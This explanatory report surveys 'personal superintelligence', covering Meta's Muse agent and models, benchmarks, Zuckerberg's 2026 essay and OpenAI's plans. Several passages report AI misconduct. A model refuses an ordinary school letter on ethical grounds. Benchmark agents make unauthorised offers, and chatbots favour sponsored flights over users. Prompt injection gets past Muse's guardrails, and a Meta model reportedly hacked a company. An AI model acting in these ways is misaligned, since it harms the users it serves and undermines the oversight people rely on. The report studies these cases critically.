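# The race to build personal superintelligence, and when it might arrive

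## What personal superintelligence means

Personal superintelligence is Meta's name for an AI that is more capable than people and uses detailed knowledge of one person to work towards that person's goals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, introduced the idea on July 30, 2025 in a letter of about 600 words titled *Personal Superintelligence*. "Superintelligence" refers to the AI's ability, while "personal" covers what information it has about its user, what it may do for them, whose interests it serves and what it costs.

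### The letter of July 2025

Zuckerberg began by writing that in the preceding months Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". Nearly all the rest was about how people would use it. He promised to bring superintelligence to everyone, to help with whatever they want to do, from making things to being a better friend. He also expected glasses that see and hear what their wearer does to become people's main computing devices. He gave no date for any of this. He thought the rest of the decade would probably settle what superintelligence is for, but he did not predict that it would arrive by 2030.

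He also contrasted Meta with unnamed competitors, who he said wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. That no longer matches how OpenAI, at least, describes its aims. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), wrote that they did not want to automate everything and meant to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

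Zuckerberg didn't define superintelligence in the letter or say how anyone would know that Meta had built it. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025), which covered the company's earnings call that day, defined it as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", and Zuckerberg told investors it was probably years rather than quarters away. CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg touts the potential of "personal superintelligence" — and glasses* reported that Meta defines it more loosely as AI that teaches itself and surpasses human cognition. Neither definition includes a test for whether an AI meets it.

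Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, called the word "superintelligence" vague, and Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Is Out of Ideas* dismissed it as a new label for AGI. Om Malik, a journalist who has covered Meta since it was a campus website, estimated in om.co's *Decoding Zuck’s Superintelligence Memo* that about a quarter of Zuckerberg's letter was real strategy. He took that quarter seriously because an assistant of this kind needs unusual access to a person's life, and he thinks Meta already holds the richest data anywhere on people's preferences and relationships.

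### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on which people and which tasks, and Sam Altman has called the term "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the median human. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Other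 forecasters look for a measurable effect on the whole economy.

Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must finish perhaps ten times sooner. An AI could outdo every individual physicist, lawyer and programmer and still not meet that definition, so two forecasters who name the same year for superintelligence may be predicting quite different machines. Both definitions require breadth. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain.

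Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Chips, electricity and money limit it. Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model for users, which costs money for as long as people use the product. Because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, researchers also use the term effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by those gains. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, about 2.5 times more spending, and algorithms about 3 times more efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year, with considerable uncertainty.

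Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of the research. If each gain speeds up the next, progress could be faster than exponential, at least until shortages of chips, energy or time for experiments slow it down. People also use the phrase for weaker forms of self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes bounded self-refinement, such as a model revising its own draft answer, from an open-ended loop in which AI systems design and train their successors. Zuckerberg did not say which kind he meant in his remark about systems improving themselves. The remark could be true of bounded self-refinement alone, so it does not give investors evidence of an open-ended loop.

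A personal agent is a product that remembers its user and acts for them, such as by sending email or buying things. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) identifies persistence as its defining feature, meaning that memories, settings and records of past tool use carry over between sessions and shape what the agent does. Meta's Muse is one example. An agent can meet this definition without being more intelligent than its user.

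### What "personal" asks for

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in an August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which covers all four parts of the word's meaning. It describes an agent that understands its user, works around the clock, puts the user's goals ahead of the company's, and is free or affordable.

The right response to a request can depend on who is asking. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, describes an agent that buys a game controller as requested, but the controller doesn't work with the user's console. Knowing the user is part of what "personal" means, but it is also partly a matter of capability, because it requires memory. Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage of long-term memories as a tenth of general intelligence. They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025 and now well out of date, full marks in mathematics and zero for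 storing memories.

*Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of permission, based on how much the user hands over to the agent. At the lowest, the agent automates fragments of a task while the user does the rest. At the highest, it decides and acts alone within an agreed domain, and the user audits it afterwards. The paper places current products between these levels, with users moving from steering the key decisions towards stepping in at a few checkpoints. It also proposes scoring an agent as U − λP, where U is the value it delivers after its running costs (on a scale from −1 to 1), P is the work of supervising it, and λ sets how heavily that work counts. An agent that books the perfect trip after asking forty questions can therefore score lower than one that books a less impressive trip after asking two.

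Loyalty is harder to see from outside. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is legally required to put another person's interests first, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational AI currently owes its users no such duty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) traces the problem to the developer's conflict of interest, since a company that gains from keeping people engaged also controls how its assistant behaves. Each reply can look helpful on its own, so users cannot reliably tell whose interest it served. Correcting a bad behaviour does not remove the conflict.

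Meta has more to prove on privacy than most companies because its core business is advertising. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, recalls Meta's 2018 admission that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Sherry Turkle of MIT, whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks the agent would take over parts of family life that other people savour, an objection that no privacy setting would address.

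Whether personal superintelligence is available "for everyone" depends on its price, since every action an agent takes uses inference, which costs money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. But the newest models may need far more compute than today's, so people could have 2026's best AI for almost nothing and still be unable to afford the latest superintelligence.

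### Three test cases

An assistant needn't be cleverer than a person to book travel reliably, and faithful service can take little intelligence once the task is well defined. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) is a booking test that separately scores whether an agent picks what the user would have picked, sends the provider only the details it needs, asks before sharing sensitive ones, stays within its authority and reports honestly. A simple hand-written program passed every scenario. It followed the newest note about the user's wishes, opened the options in order of price and asked only the questions the situation required. Seventeen open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in between 2% and 82% of scenarios. However, the scenarios follow a script, and the program would probably break on a real airline's website.

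A model that can find the right flight may still not recommend it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots behave when the company's interests differ from the user's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that most of the 23 frontier models in that study recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after a soft nudge from the chatbot's operator. In the later paper's own trials on ten open-source models, the best counter-request a user could type cut such recommendations 47-fold, which suggests that the models could already do better. A travel assistant that resists such nudges, and that its user can afford, is personal, but it is not a superintelligence.

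AI has already proved famous theorems. Genewein and colleagues list, among other results, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. A model that excelled only at such proofs and knew nothing about its user would not be personal. Like AlphaGo, it would also not be a superintelligence, because it would be superior in only one field. If it were equally superior in law, biology, engineering and nearly everything else, it would be a superintelligence, but still not a personal one, because it would have no memory of its user and no authority to act for them.

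To count as personal superintelligence, a system has to exceed experts at nearly all intellectual work and use that ability to serve one user, within the limits that user sets and at a price they can afford. An assistant that books travel reliably but is superhuman only at mathematics would be too narrow to qualify. In August 2026, Zuckerberg still placed superintelligence "in the next few years".

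### Two races

Firms are therefore competing to build both the strongest model and the product that people will trust with their money, messages and calendars. In his August essay, Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead in models incredibly valuable and wrote that people will not adopt agents they do not trust. Altman and Pachocki called frontier capability "only part of the job".

The best evidence that a lead in models does not automatically bring a lead in trust comes from an experiment with office work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a day's work in simulated organisations where other AI models played their colleagues. The tasks were technically easy but socially awkward. In one, a network broadcast has displaced a local show, and the agent, as programming director, must not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. The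 best agent, Astra 6.2, got this right in one of three runs and made the unauthorised offer in the other two. It solved 84.0% of all tasks at least once, but 50.0% every time.

Barres and colleagues then compared the models' results with a broad index of general capability. Whether a model kept information confidential was only weakly related to its place on the index (a correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match). On all the other checks, the correlation was 0.87. Extra reasoning cut failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

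The correlation is based on only eleven models, and results from an office may not apply to a household. The average agent also did better than professionals in the same role on everything except discretion, where it did no better, so human performance is a lower bar than it may seem. Liu's results point partly the other way, since success in serving the user rose from 10% for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 4 family to 82% for the largest. General ability probably helps with much of what makes an agent dependable, but it seems to help least with restraint, which matters a great deal in an agent that has a person's passwords and payment card.

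A forecast for one race need not hold for the other. A laboratory could build a superintelligence and keep it for its own research, a possibility that worries Zuckerberg, leaving the public without access to it. Or billions of people could come to rely on agents no smarter than a competent secretary while superintelligence is still years away. Even an accurate forecast of when AI will outperform the best experts wouldn't establish when people could sensibly trust it to pay their bills. The two races do affect each other, since a stronger model usually makes a better agent and a popular agent brings in money for compute. Recursive self-improvement could weaken that link, because a firm whose AI did most of its research might pull ahead on capability with hardly any consumers.

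## Meta: from the 2025 letter to the Muse agent

When Zuckerberg published his letter in July 2025, Meta had no model near the frontier. The two versions of Llama 4, its newest model, had scored 18 and 13 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles by running a set of benchmarks on every major model. Meta hired heavily that summer, put its AI work under a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and released no major new model until the following April. By October 2026 it had a model within two points of the top of the index and a personal agent that more than 10 million people had set up. The agent is called Muse, while Muse Spark, Muse Wonder, Muse Glimmer and Muse Ember are models.

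### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, came out on April 8, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 on the index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It did less well at agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and Meta needed that ability for the agent it had promised everyone. It scored 1427 on a test of realistic office tasks, against 1676 for GPT-5.4.

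Meta released three updates in the next five months that fixed much of this. On a second version of the office test, the rating rose from 1144 for the April model to 1376 for Muse Spark 1.1 in July, 1615 for version 1.2 in August and 1709 for version 1.3 in September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that version 1.1 also had a lower hallucination rate, meaning how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. The rate fell from 73% to 38%. Accuracy slipped from 45% to 41%, so the model gave fewer wrong answers because it declined more questions, which is useful in an agent with access to a payment card.

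With version 1.1, Meta also began selling developers access to its models. Weiss (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing", and *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives the rates as $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Meta kept those rates for version 1.3, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) puts that version's cost at $0.55 per index task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same overall score but cost $0.95 per task.

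Meta's position against its rivals is hard to follow because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its index, so scores can be compared across a row but not down a column. The strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* later listed the same model at 36. The ranking also depends on which laboratories are included. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) put Meta joint third among American laboratories in August, but Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was also ahead of it.

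| Date in 2026 | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark: 52 | Claude Opus 4.6: higher | GPT-5.4: higher |
| July 10 | Muse Spark 1.1: 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2: 54 | Claude Opus 5: 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3: 61 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder Full: 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
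| October 27 to November 9 | Muse Wonder: 44 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 |

Meta trailed Anthropic by nine points in July and by two in October, when it released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, quotes Zuckerberg calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". That description was fair for Muse Wonder Full at the time, since Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher.

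Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60% of it rests on tests with private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot easily train their models to pass. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists Muse Wonder at 44 on this version, fourteen points below Claude Opus 5.5. The earlier score of 56 belonged to Muse Wonder Full, which Meta offers only to subscribers of its coding product, so the 44 does not represent a fall from 56. Meta plans to put the ordinary Muse Wonder into the agent, which makes the 44 more relevant to Muse users.

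Meta had anticipated the suspicion that its models do best on familiar tests. *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares scores on the kinds of task Meta had trained for with scores on tasks it had not, at several levels of reasoning effort. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted, which the paper attributes to its larger base model. However, Meta chose both sets of tasks, so a score for Muse Wonder Full on the new private tests would be better evidence.

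Muse Wonder Full had mixed results on individual tests. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* that it passed 13.1% of tasks on a strict test of legal work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 8.6%. It also led two tests of long software projects, although Meta cautions in its documentation that one of those comparisons was uncontrolled. Claude Opus 5.5 beat it at rebuilding a complete program from scratch (70.5% to 59%) and at operating a computer, which is a large part of what a personal agent does.

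Meta released both models before publishing its full safety report. Riley notes that the company could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full, without safeguards, would cross its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" with safeguards, which include separate filters for inputs and outputs. A month earlier, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* that Meta was spending more on safety but, unlike other leading laboratories, had not needed to pause any work.

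Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, is also far too expensive to give to everyone, at $6.95 per index task. Muse Ember, a small model from November, costs $0.14 per task, but it scores 36 and declines to answer 64% of questions on a test of factual knowledge. Meta plans to offer Muse Wonder in the agent to paying subscribers first and to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else. For now, free users are likely to get a much weaker model.

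### A partial return to open models

Meta had become known among developers for Llama, a family of open-weight models. Muse Spark was its first model without open weights, a change that *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot to a closed alternative.

The company partly reversed course on August 10, when it released Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and can run on a single graphics chip. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it five points above a Google model of the same size and about level with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model 33 times larger, but slightly below Qwen3.6 27B, another Chinese model. The firm also found Muse Glimmer's licence more permissive than Llama 4's. By October, Meta had released a second open-weight model, Muse Spark Open.

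Zuckerberg's support for open models goes further than Meta's own releases. In his August essay for Meta, he opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked the US government to protect distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic had accused the Chinese firm DeepSeek of distilling its models. But Zuckerberg promised to release only "some" open models, and Muse Glimmer scored about 35 when Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta was selling, scored 54. Both versions of Muse Wonder are closed. Developers who built on Llama could once download and keep Meta's best model, but now they have to use a smaller one or pay by the token.

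### How the agent works

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States, and later extended it to Canada. People message it much as they would a person, in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it keeps working after they close the app. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* lists subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, though Wang expected the free version to be enough for the vast majority of users.

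Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. Other people's agents cannot reach this machine, which contains a browser the user can watch, a memory of what the user has said, and a locked store for passwords and payment details. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can use a password without seeing it. Mathrubhumi (2026) explains that Muse handles stand-in codes instead of the real credentials.

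A second AI system, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but is isolated from Muse. Before any action Muse proposes can reach the internet, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Users decide which services Muse may connect to and can, for example, let it read email but not send any. They can also limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step start approving without looking, so Muse is meant to ask only about sensitive actions and to proceed with actions the user has already authorised.

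Suppose someone asks Muse to buy a game controller for under $60. Muse first checks its memory and finds that the user once mentioned which console they own. It then opens its browser and compares shops, with Sentinel checking each connection. Requests to view a product page should go straight through. If a shop requires an account, Muse logs in with the stored password, still without seeing it.

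Muse then fills the basket and asks to pay. Because a purchase is a sensitive action, Sentinel holds it and the user receives a request for approval. If they agree, Link, a payment service from Stripe, generates a single-use card number, which Muse uses to check out. Neither the shop nor Muse sees the user's real card details. Muse adds the purchase to a log of everything it has done and plans to do. Link's purchase protection covers the controller if it arrives damaged and the order is eligible.

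These measures protect the user's password and card number much better than they protect the user's judgement. A one-time card doesn't help a user who approves the wrong controller at a bad price. Mathrubhumi reports that tests before the launch found Muse vulnerable to prompt injection, and that such attacks occasionally got past its guardrails. In these attacks, text on a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. Sentinel ought to catch an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. But if the hidden text told Muse to prefer one overpriced controller, the resulting request would look like any other purchase, and only an attentive user would catch it.

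Some businesses may refuse to deal with Muse. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Meta is working with Walmart, Shopify and others on a shared standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, so that a customer's agent can deal directly with a shop's agent instead of clicking through the shop's website.

For now, privacy depends largely on Meta's policies. Meta says it does not share conversations, or anything else on the virtual machine, with its advertising systems. By default, it can train its models on what people ask, but they can opt out. A planned version, Muse Confidential VM, would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta couldn't read it. Meta promised to release this version before the end of 2026, and in October Zuckerberg still described it as coming soon.

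### The first six weeks

Zuckerberg gave the first usage figures on Meta's October 21 earnings call. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent, and about a quarter of them used it on a given day. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Orders in the first week were so large that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits. According to a Chinese translation of the call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), over a quarter of users had done something related to shopping, and the average purchase figure includes travel.

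All of these figures come from Meta, and they describe interest better than performance. Setting up an agent is free and takes a few minutes. A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million people a day, which is a strong start for a new product but less than a tenth of one percent of the 3.64 billion who use Meta's apps daily. Those 2.5 million may not be the same people each day. A few flights and hotel rooms could also raise the average purchase well above what a typical user spends.

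Zuckerberg also said that Muse was retaining users at more than twice the early rate of Threads, Meta's text-based social network. That is the more encouraging comparison, though after only six weeks novelty could explain some of it. The figures omit much better measures of whether Muse works: how many tasks it finished correctly, how many purchases people returned, how often Sentinel wrongly blocked or allowed something, and how many users pay.

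Meta expects to earn money from subscriptions and from a fee that businesses pay when Muse helps them make a sale. Osmonbekov points out that this would give Meta more influence over which businesses people find. The fee also recreates the conflict of interest from the tests with sponsored flights. It needn't distort Muse's choices if every business pays the same rate. But if rates vary, or if Muse favours businesses that pay over those that don't, Muse would be acting partly for the businesses while serving as the user's agent.

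On the call, Zuckerberg also raised the possibility of letting users link Muse to Meta's other apps to better personalise their content and ads. That is compatible with the launch promise as long as linking stays optional. How freely people choose will depend on how Meta words the question and what they lose by declining.

### Glasses

The 2025 letter made glasses central to personal superintelligence, and Meta has shifted money toward them. Zuckerberg told investors that Muse would reach Meta's smart glasses in November 2026. He also said that Reality Labs, Meta's headset and glasses division, would slow its work on virtual reality and put personal superintelligence first. The division's sales fell 6% to $443 million in the third quarter because people bought fewer Quest headsets, although sales of AI glasses grew strongly. Meta expects the division to lose about $15 billion next year, less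 than this year.

Meta does not plan to make much profit on the hardware. Zuckerberg wants cheap glasses to bring in subscribers to Muse, which he expects to become the main reason to own the glasses. The glasses would also give the agent information beyond what its user types, says or connects to it. In his August essay, Zuckerberg described an agent that watches him train and comments on his form.

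The people around the wearer are a harder problem because they haven't agreed to anything. Meta handled a similar question badly in July, when it let users apply AI editing to photos that other people had posted publicly on Instagram. Weiss reports that the company did not ask for those people's explicit permission and that many were outraged. An agent that remembers what its user sees will also remember other people, but only the user controls the privacy settings that Meta has described for Muse.

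### The argument for spreading superintelligence

Four weeks before Muse launched, Meta published Zuckerberg's 6,500-word argument that the safest thing to do with superintelligence is to give it to everyone. He argues that because people's values conflict, any single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, however benevolent its makers. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as in democracies and markets, and he thinks a superintelligence held by a few would escape those checks, whereas giving it to everybody would strengthen them. He concludes that AI should be as widely distributed as possible, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to keep powerful models to themselves.

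People's values clearly conflict, but a system can be acceptable to nearly everyone without pleasing everyone, as a good constitution is. Even people with opposite politics share an interest in not being robbed or poisoned. The premise also concerns only whose values an AI should follow, not whether developers can make an AI reliably follow anyone's. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable than people. He asked this days after news broke that a Meta model had hacked another company.

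Zuckerberg's answer depends on an unusual view of alignment, which means making AI pursue its intended goals. He thinks most laboratories use it to impose a central set of values, citing a leading model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Meta's agents, he says, will pursue their user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He argues that people won't adopt agents they distrust, so if billions use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests.

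The complaint about the school letter is reasonable, but that last step doesn't follow. Billions of users would show that people trust their agents, but the agents might still not deserve that trust, particularly when users often can't tell whose interest a recommendation served. An agent that fully shares its user's goals will help a fraudster just as much as anyone else. The legal and safety limits protect the fraudster's victims, and Meta would still have to decide where most of those limits lie and enforce them on every agent at once.

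### The lawyer and the hacker

To show how checks would work, Zuckerberg imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and so wins in court even when they are in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other.

This is probably right about people who now have no lawyer at all. A tenant with even a competent AI would be better placed to challenge an eviction, and today's models, with a best score of 13.1% on that strict legal test, have plenty of room to improve. But even if everyone had the same model, some people would have more compute, because Zuckerberg proposes an auction in which they can pay for it. A landlord who buys a thousand times as much could have the AI examine every document and rehearse every argument, while the tenant's would stop at the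 free allowance. The gap between them might narrow, but it would not close. The two brilliant lawyers in the example also check each other only because a court that neither controls decides the case, and Zuckerberg's agents would need something similar for most of their disputes.

His other example is hacking. He says one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the flaws in their own systems. He points to open-source software, which he considers more secure because more people can inspect it, and to a recent security incident in which Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities.

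Defenders have one advantage, which is that a company can run the AI on its own code and fix what it finds before anyone else sees the code. After that, the attacker can move faster, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to find them all, write the repairs and get them installed. If both sides receive a much better model on the same morning, the attacker can use it that afternoon, but a hospital may take months to update an old server. Zuckerberg expects AI to eventually make most code provably secure, at which point a cleverer attacker would gain little. That seems plausible for software, but it leaves open how much damage people would suffer in the meantime.

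Zuckerberg accepts that extra protection is needed in the near term. He proposes that laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the finished model comes out. This sensible idea could protect a power grid, but it would do less for a clinic or a small shop, which would get the new model on the same day as its attackers. Delaying the release would give clinics and shops more time, but he warns that America could lose its lead if the delay lasted even a month.

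The proposal also makes Zuckerberg's case for safety depend on deliberate inequality as well as wide distribution. He writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they guard against, and that they will sometimes have more advanced models. Somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of central decision he distrusts elsewhere.

Biological weapons fit the pattern least well, because nobody can patch human bodies the way they patch software. Zuckerberg admits there is little history to go on. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments and adjust the strategy if harmful cases appear. But a single engineered epidemic could do far too much harm for us to learn by waiting for the first cases, as we reasonably can with most technologies. Meta's safeguards on Muse Wonder Full suggest that the company does not intend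 to wait.

### Many agents on one company's servers

Even if competing agents do check one another, Muse may not supply them. Every Muse runs on Meta's servers and uses Meta's models, and a Meta system decides what each one may do on the internet. Ten million users have genuinely diverse goals, but Meta could change how all their agents behave with one update, and a flaw in the model would affect all of them at once. Encryption would stop Meta from reading what an agent knows, but Meta would still control how the agent thinks.

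Zuckerberg's business strategy could also reduce competition among AI laboratories. He told investors that billions of Muse agents working together could do more for people than separate ones, and that he wants to build this network as fast as possible. A network that becomes more useful as it grows tends to draw people away from its rivals. His essay relies on several laboratories with different values to balance one another, but if Muse succeeded completely, fewer of them would remain. In the essay, he also worries that a self-improving AI could become more powerful than all the others combined, which no number of personal agents would prevent.

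Meta has made some concessions to this concern. Zuckerberg says no one, including himself, should decide alone whether to release a model, so Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. But he still controls the company, and a new class of non-voting shares, due in January 2027, will let Meta raise money and pay staff without weakening that control.

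Advertising, which the essay doesn't discuss, brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 98%. Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with laboratories that build AI for companies and governments, and says that Meta gives power to individuals. Yet businesses pay for nearly everything Meta provides to those individuals, and they would also pay for most purchases made through Muse. Meta therefore has its own interests in the choices its agents make. This doesn't prove that Muse will act against its users' interests, and Meta has a strong commercial reason to keep their trust.

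Open weights would do more to disperse power. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer on their own computer has a model that Meta cannot alter, watch or switch off. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open models. But Lane thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used models Meta designed, even fully open ones, and he wants as much competition as possible. By that standard, Muse Glimmer is a modest start, since it comes from Meta and is much weaker than Meta's closed models.

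## OpenAI: a personal AGI and an automated researcher

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and is trying to build an AI that can do the company's research. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has not said whether a personal AGI would have to meet that definition, what it would cost or when people would get it. It has set a date of March 2028 for the automated researcher and publishes figures on its progress.

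### The plan of June 2026

Altman and Pachocki set three goals: an automated AI researcher that does a growing share of research while people can still steer it, faster economic growth with gains that everyone shares, and the personal AGI. They compare AI to the electricity that reached American farms in the 1920s. Electricity first replaced lamps and hand pumps, and only later made possible things nobody had planned.

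The automated researcher is supposed to help produce the personal AGI in three ways. It would make models more capable, and Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. It would also make models cheaper, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI. Finally, it would work on alignment, which Altman and Pachocki consider too hard to solve quickly without AI.

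OpenAI's own use of agents shows the need for cheaper AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A $20 monthly subscription comes to about 67 cents a day, or 3,600 times less. If the cost of running a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, the minimum rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the subscription would cover that much work after about six years. Most households need far less help than an AI researcher, so they might not have to wait that long. Better algorithms and the huge data centres OpenAI has committed to would shorten the wait for everyone.

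Alignment is the weakest part of the plan. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It hopes that automated researchers will help solve these problems, but people would then have to judge safety work done by systems they do not fully trust. That could still succeed if checking a safety method is much easier than inventing one.

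### ChatGPT as an assistant

OpenAI planned a personal assistant before Zuckerberg wrote his letter. An internal strategy paper for the first half of 2025 described turning ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that knows its user and can do most things a capable person could with a computer. The paper became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. In January 2026, Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, repeated the goal for the year ahead. A month later, the company hired the creator of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to work on personal agents.

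By then OpenAI had already released most of the parts. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations. Software saves notes about the user, finds relevant pieces of old chats and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. This works as memory in practice, but the notes are stored outside the model, which doesn't learn from the conversations. The feature is therefore consistent with the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing memories.

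Users can also connect services such as email and calendars. In July 2025 OpenAI added an agent that operates a browser on a virtual computer and asks before it buys anything. In September it added Pulse, which does research overnight and presents suggestions in the morning. Pulse was at first available only to people on the $200 monthly plan. Someone who has been asking about Lisbon and has a flight in their calendar might wake up to a list of restaurants near their hotel. About a year later, Meta launched Muse, which combines these abilities in one product.

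Codex gives a better idea of how much work people hand over. OpenAI released it in April 2025 as a programming tool and later extended it to other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one job that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times more AI output in June 2026 than in November 2025.

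OpenAI employs or pays everyone who wrote that paper, and these figures measure use, so they count a ten-hour job even if it produces nothing worth keeping. Still, people who keep submitting longer jobs probably find that some of them get completed. The growth in use also came largely from work, whereas Muse's most common use is shopping.

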